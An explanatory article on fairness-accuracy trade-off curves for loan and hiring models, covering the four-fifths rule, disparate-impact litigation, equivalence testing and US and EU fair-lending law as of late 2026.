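The slope of a trade-off curve shows how much the error rate rises when the disparity is reduced a little further. In the loan example, removing one more percentage point of disparity adds 0.05 percentage points of error at δ = 0.125 and 0.10 points at exact parity. For every 1,000 applicants, that is half an extra error at δ = 0.125 and one at exact parity.

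### The slope as a price

A lender can choose a threshold shift by deciding how many additional mistakes it would accept to remove one point of disparity. If it would accept up to 0.8 per 1,000 applicants, the right shift is t = 0.08, where the disparity is 5 points. If it would accept one or more per 1,000, it should go all the way to parity. The calculation also works in reverse: someone who has chosen a limit of 5 points is acting as if removing a point of disparity were worth about 0.8 additional mistakes per 1,000 applicants, and can ask whether that seems right.

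The average increase in error per point of disparity removed can be misleading. Exact parity removes 25 points of disparity and adds 1.25 points of error, an average of 0.05 per point. But removing the first few points of disparity adds almost no error, while removing the last point adds twice the average. Going from a 5-point gap to parity accounts for a fifth of the reduction in disparity but adds 0.45 points of error, more than a third of the total increase.

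Measured slopes are noisy. The best rules at δ = 0.05 and δ = 0 disagree on only 2.5% of applicants, so a test on 4,500 people gives a difference in error of 0.45 points with a 95% interval of ±0.46. The measured slope could be anywhere from about zero to twice its true value. If the scores are accurate near the cut-offs, t is a better estimate of the slope.

A lender with several branches and one overall limit on the gap should use the same t in all of them. Imposing the same limit on every branch instead usually lowers accuracy. Suppose two branches have the same number and mix of applicants, and the slope is 0.10 in one and 0.02 in the other. If the gap grows by a point in the first branch and shrinks by a point in the second, the overall gap stays the same, but the first branch avoids five times as many errors as the second adds.

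### When the two mistakes have different costs

To express the trade-off in money, the lender needs to know what each decision earns or loses. Suppose a repaid loan earns $300 and a default loses $700. Approving an applicant is then profitable if their score is above 0.7. The table compares this lender with two others that have the same applicants.

| Gain from a repaid loan, loss from a default | $500, $500 | $300, $700 | $100, $900 |
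|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable common cut-off | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Selection rates (group 1, group 0) | 62.5%, 37.5% | 37.5%, 12.5% | 12.5%, 0% |
| Profit per 1,000 applicants | $106,250 | $31,250 | $3,125 |
| Selection rate under the most profitable parity rule | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Profit per 1,000 applicants under parity | $100,000 | $25,000 | $0 |

The first two lenders both lose $6,250 by moving to parity, because the scores are evenly spread and the same number of people lie just above and below each cut-off. Removing the last percentage point of disparity costs each lender $500 per 1,000 applicants, and removing a point halfway along the curve costs $250. But the total loss is 6% of the first lender's profit and 20% of the second's. The third lender starts with half the disparity and still can't lend profitably under parity. The best applicants in group 0 have a score of 0.8,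 so the loss on them cancels the gain on the best applicants in group 1, and the cheapest way to reach parity is to lend to nobody.

Unequal costs therefore move both ends of the curve. They change which applicants are borderline and, because real scores are rarely spread evenly, how steep the curve is.

The lender's cut-off of 0.7 counts only the lender's own gains and losses. If a repaid loan is also worth $900 to the borrower and a default costs the borrower another $600, the total gain is $1,200 and the total loss is $1,300. The best cut-off for lender and borrower together is then 0.52. A regulator who counts the borrower's gains and losses can therefore draw a different curve from the lender's, even if the two agree on every score.

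### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit on disparity comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

In the loan example with equal costs, raising the ratio of selection rates from 0.6 to 0.8 adds at least 0.38 points of error, compared with 1.25 points for full parity. Raising group 0's rate by one point increases the ratio as much as lowering group 1's by 1.25 points, so the solution that adds the least error moves group 0's cut-off further than group 1's. The selection rates become 45.1% for group 0 and 56.4% for group 1, which leaves a gap of 11.3 points.

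The same rule costs a selective lender more. With a cut-off of 0.7, the ratio starts at 0.33, and raising it to 0.8 costs $3,735 per 1,000 applicants, or 60% of the cost of parity. The lender with equal gains and losses pays about $1,900, or 30%.

Legally, the four-fifths rule is a rough guide to which procedures deserve a closer look. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't make a procedure illegal, because the employer can still justify it. Under the guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant. The rule applies to employment, although analysts often borrow it for lending, as Alcarva did.

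The rule also ignores sample size. Suppose an employer selects from two groups of 20 people each, and everyone has a 50% chance of being selected. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 41% pass the test, although a gap that large would almost never arise by chance if both groups were equally likely to be selected. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, now rejects the rule. A footnote in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* lists the rule among "suspect methodologies".

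### How a curve can support a legal challenge

Disparate impact is a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on one group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In US employment law, a case has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out. (The office advises the US government on legal questions from within the Justice Department, and Title VII is the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.)

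1. The challenger shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its purpose and has less impact.

The curve is most useful in the third step. Suppose the lender's current model has an error of 29.5% and a disparity of 25 points. On the data-limit curve, the same error is possible with a disparity of 5.6 points. A model above the frontier therefore has an alternative that is less discriminatory and at least as accurate, but a model on the frontier does not, even if its disparity is large.

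Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, make a related argument about constitutional law, which requires a policy that classifies people by race to be narrowly tailored to its purpose. They argue that narrow tailoring should require a policy on the frontier. Their example is a technology company that predicts job performance from the number of elective computer science courses a candidate took. In their simulated data, this number predicts performance well for the majority but hardly at all for minority candidates, some of whom avoided the courses because they felt alienated. A model that ignores group membership relies on the number for everyone and rejects many strong minority candidates. A model that takes group membership into account is more accurate and, by many measures, fairer.

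A challenger can't win a case with the curve alone. The data limit shows room for improvement, but the challenger needs an actual model that the firm could use with the information it has. The challenger also has to show that the firm's own model causes the gap. If a loan officer overrules the model for some applicants, for instance, the final approval rates don't isolate the model's effect.

The curve must also measure what the business is trying to achieve, or a challenger who relies on accuracy could propose a less profitable rule. For the lender who earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, a cut-off of 0.7 gives an error of 33.75% and a gap of 25 points. The parity rule with cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 is better on both axes, with an error of 30% and no gap, but it would reduce the lender's profit from $31,250 per 1,000 applicants to zero.

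### Proving that an alternative works as well

A statistical test can show that the difference in accuracy between two models is probably smaller than some margin, but it can't prove that the difference is zero. Suppose the lender's model and the alternative disagree about 12.5% of applicants. To show with 95% confidence that the alternative's error rate is at most half a percentage point higher, the challenger needs about 13,500 applicants with known outcomes, even if the measured difference is zero. For a margin of a tenth of a point, the challenger needs about 340,000.

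A test that finds no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equivalent, although it is commonly treated that way. The smaller the sample, the more likely the test is to miss a real difference. With 500 test cases, the interval for the difference is ±3.1 points, so an alternative that is clearly worse can pass as equivalent.

Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The Office of Legal Counsel says that the challenger must prove the alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and that the challenger loses if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". Few test samples are large enough to resolve a difference of a few tenths of a point. Tests such as those of Liu and Molinari can show whether a model is on the frontier, but they are subject to the same sampling error.

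A challenger can also be misled by choosing which decisions to change after seeing the outcomes. Suppose the challenger has the records of 4,500 applicants, and the lender used the most accurate rule. About 350 people in group 1 got loans and defaulted, and the lender refused about 350 good borrowers in group 0. Switching the decisions for 281 people in each of these sets would produce parity and lower the error from 28.75% to 16.25%, far below the data limit. No rule could do this for new applicants, because it would need to know their outcomes in advance.

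A flexible enough search can find a milder version of this false alternative, by fitting quirks of the records or by testing so many models that one does well by luck. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas find that formal definitions of such an algorithm run into fundamental difficulties when there are no held-out data on which to compare models. They conclude that a definition can't be purely quantitative and must include a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on a firm's own search for alternatives, but consider these limits weak.

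The best protection is for the challenger to finalize the alternative model before seeing the test data, then compare both models on later applicants. Even a real improvement can disappear if the mix of applicants changes, so a firm that adopts the alternative should repeat the comparison.

### How much accuracy a firm should give up

Requiring an alternative to be equally effective means that no accuracy can be given up to reduce disparity. In its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision on housing, the Supreme Court described an alternative that "serves the entity's legitimate needs", which a court could read as allowing a small loss of accuracy. The table shows how much the choice between these standards matters in the loan example, starting from the most accurate rule, which has a gap of 25 points.

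| Permitted increase in error | Smallest gap, group-aware | Smallest gap, group-blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 points | 25.0 points |
| 0.1 points | 17.9 points | 24.7 points |
| 0.5 points | 9.2 points | 23.4 points |
| 1.25 points | 0 | 20.9 points |

For a group-aware lender, the curve is flat near maximum accuracy, so tolerating a loss of a tenth of a point of accuracy can remove more than a quarter of the parity gap. That loss is much smaller than the sampling error in most tests.

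Upstart, a US lending platform, and its fair-lending monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to reduce a gap in approval rates. In 2020 Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its credit model as the monitor. Relman Colfax found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model with a smaller gap, but Upstart objected that the alternative was less accurate. They still disagreed when Relman Colfax published its final report in 2024.

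A trade-off curve could have made that disagreement more precise without settling it. It can show that reducing disparity by one more point adds, say, half a mistake per 1,000 applicants, but whether a company should have to accept those extra mistakes is a legal and moral question.

### Bans on using group membership

US lenders and employers mostly can't legally use the group-aware column of the table. Ho and Xiang point out that separate cut-offs for each race would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlaws adjusting aptitude test scores by race. The relevant comparison for a challenger is therefore with the group-blind frontier, where even the first step towards parity adds 0.3 points of error for each point of disparity removed. For the model with an error of 29.5%, the best legal alternative at the same accuracy has a gap of 22.5 points,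 rather than the 5.6 points in the group-aware column.

Ho and Xiang think that using group membership only in training carries less legal risk, because the model then appears more neutral. But it can still amount to treating people differently by race, and it often gives a worse trade-off. They see similar problems with features that stand in for race, such as names. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral feature because it expects the feature to correlate with a protected characteristic. The best group-blind rule in the loan example works similarly, adjusting decisions for people whose features reveal their group.

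The motive for choosing a model can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The city feared a disparate-impact claim but lacked strong evidence that it would have lost one. The Office of Legal Counsel now goes further and describes race-neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On this view, searching for a model with a smaller gap could put a lender at legal risk.

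This conflict is weakest when the alternative is also more accurate, because the lender then has a business reason to adopt it. Ho and Xiang think government bodies could also avoid it by relying on court decisions on public contracts, which have allowed a body to use explicit racial remedies for its own discrimination. The adjustment would have to match the body's share of responsibility for the disparity, which requires causal evidence that a trade-off curve doesn't provide. The Office of Legal Counsel likewise accepts race-based decisions only as a remedy for specific past discrimination.

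The gap is also hard to measure, because US lenders often don't record race outside mortgage lending. When they don't, analysts estimate race from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The FTC objects that this method has high error rates for racial minorities. Such errors can make a gap look smaller than it is, as the earlier example of misassigned groups showed.

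### The law in late 2026

US federal agencies have largely stopped using disparate impact since President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to eliminate its use as far as possible. The largest change for lenders came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, notes that Regulation B had contained an "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB's new rule removes that test and states that the act doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

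The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which had given lenders a lawful way to direct credit to disadvantaged groups. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

The Office of Legal Counsel supported the CFPB's reading of the act in June, reasoning that the text forbids discriminating "on the basis of" or "because" of a characteristic and does not mention effects. In 2018, under a more lenient standard for agency interpretations, the office had advised that the opposite reading was reasonable. It acknowledges that some lower courts have recognized disparate-impact claims under the act and that the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

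On 7 August the FTC announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context, though it continues to bring cases of intentional discrimination. Commissioners approved the policy statement 2–0, together with changes to obligations from three earlier cases against car dealers and an individual. The statement doesn't bind the public or the courts, or override state law.

On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts over the CFPB's rule. They object to its removal of disparate impact, its limits on special purpose credit programmes and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit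 against the rule.

In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an agency can't remove it. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional and thinks an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. But its opinion doesn't change the statute or the precedents, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* points out, so workers can still sue. The guidelines were still in effect when the office issued its opinion, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its part of them, so the four-fifths rule may soon lose its main official source. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

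The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, still allows disparate-impact claims under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules of their own. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has since passed a bill to let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing. A national lender may therefore need to look for less discriminatory models in some states while federal agencies treat the same search with suspicion.

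European law calls the equivalent concept indirect discrimination. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive covers employment and access to goods and services, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 contains a similar test. Neither sets a four-fifths threshold. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap would be strong evidence that the original model wasn't necessary. However, EU data protection law restricts the collection of ethnic data, so claimants may be unable to draw the curve.
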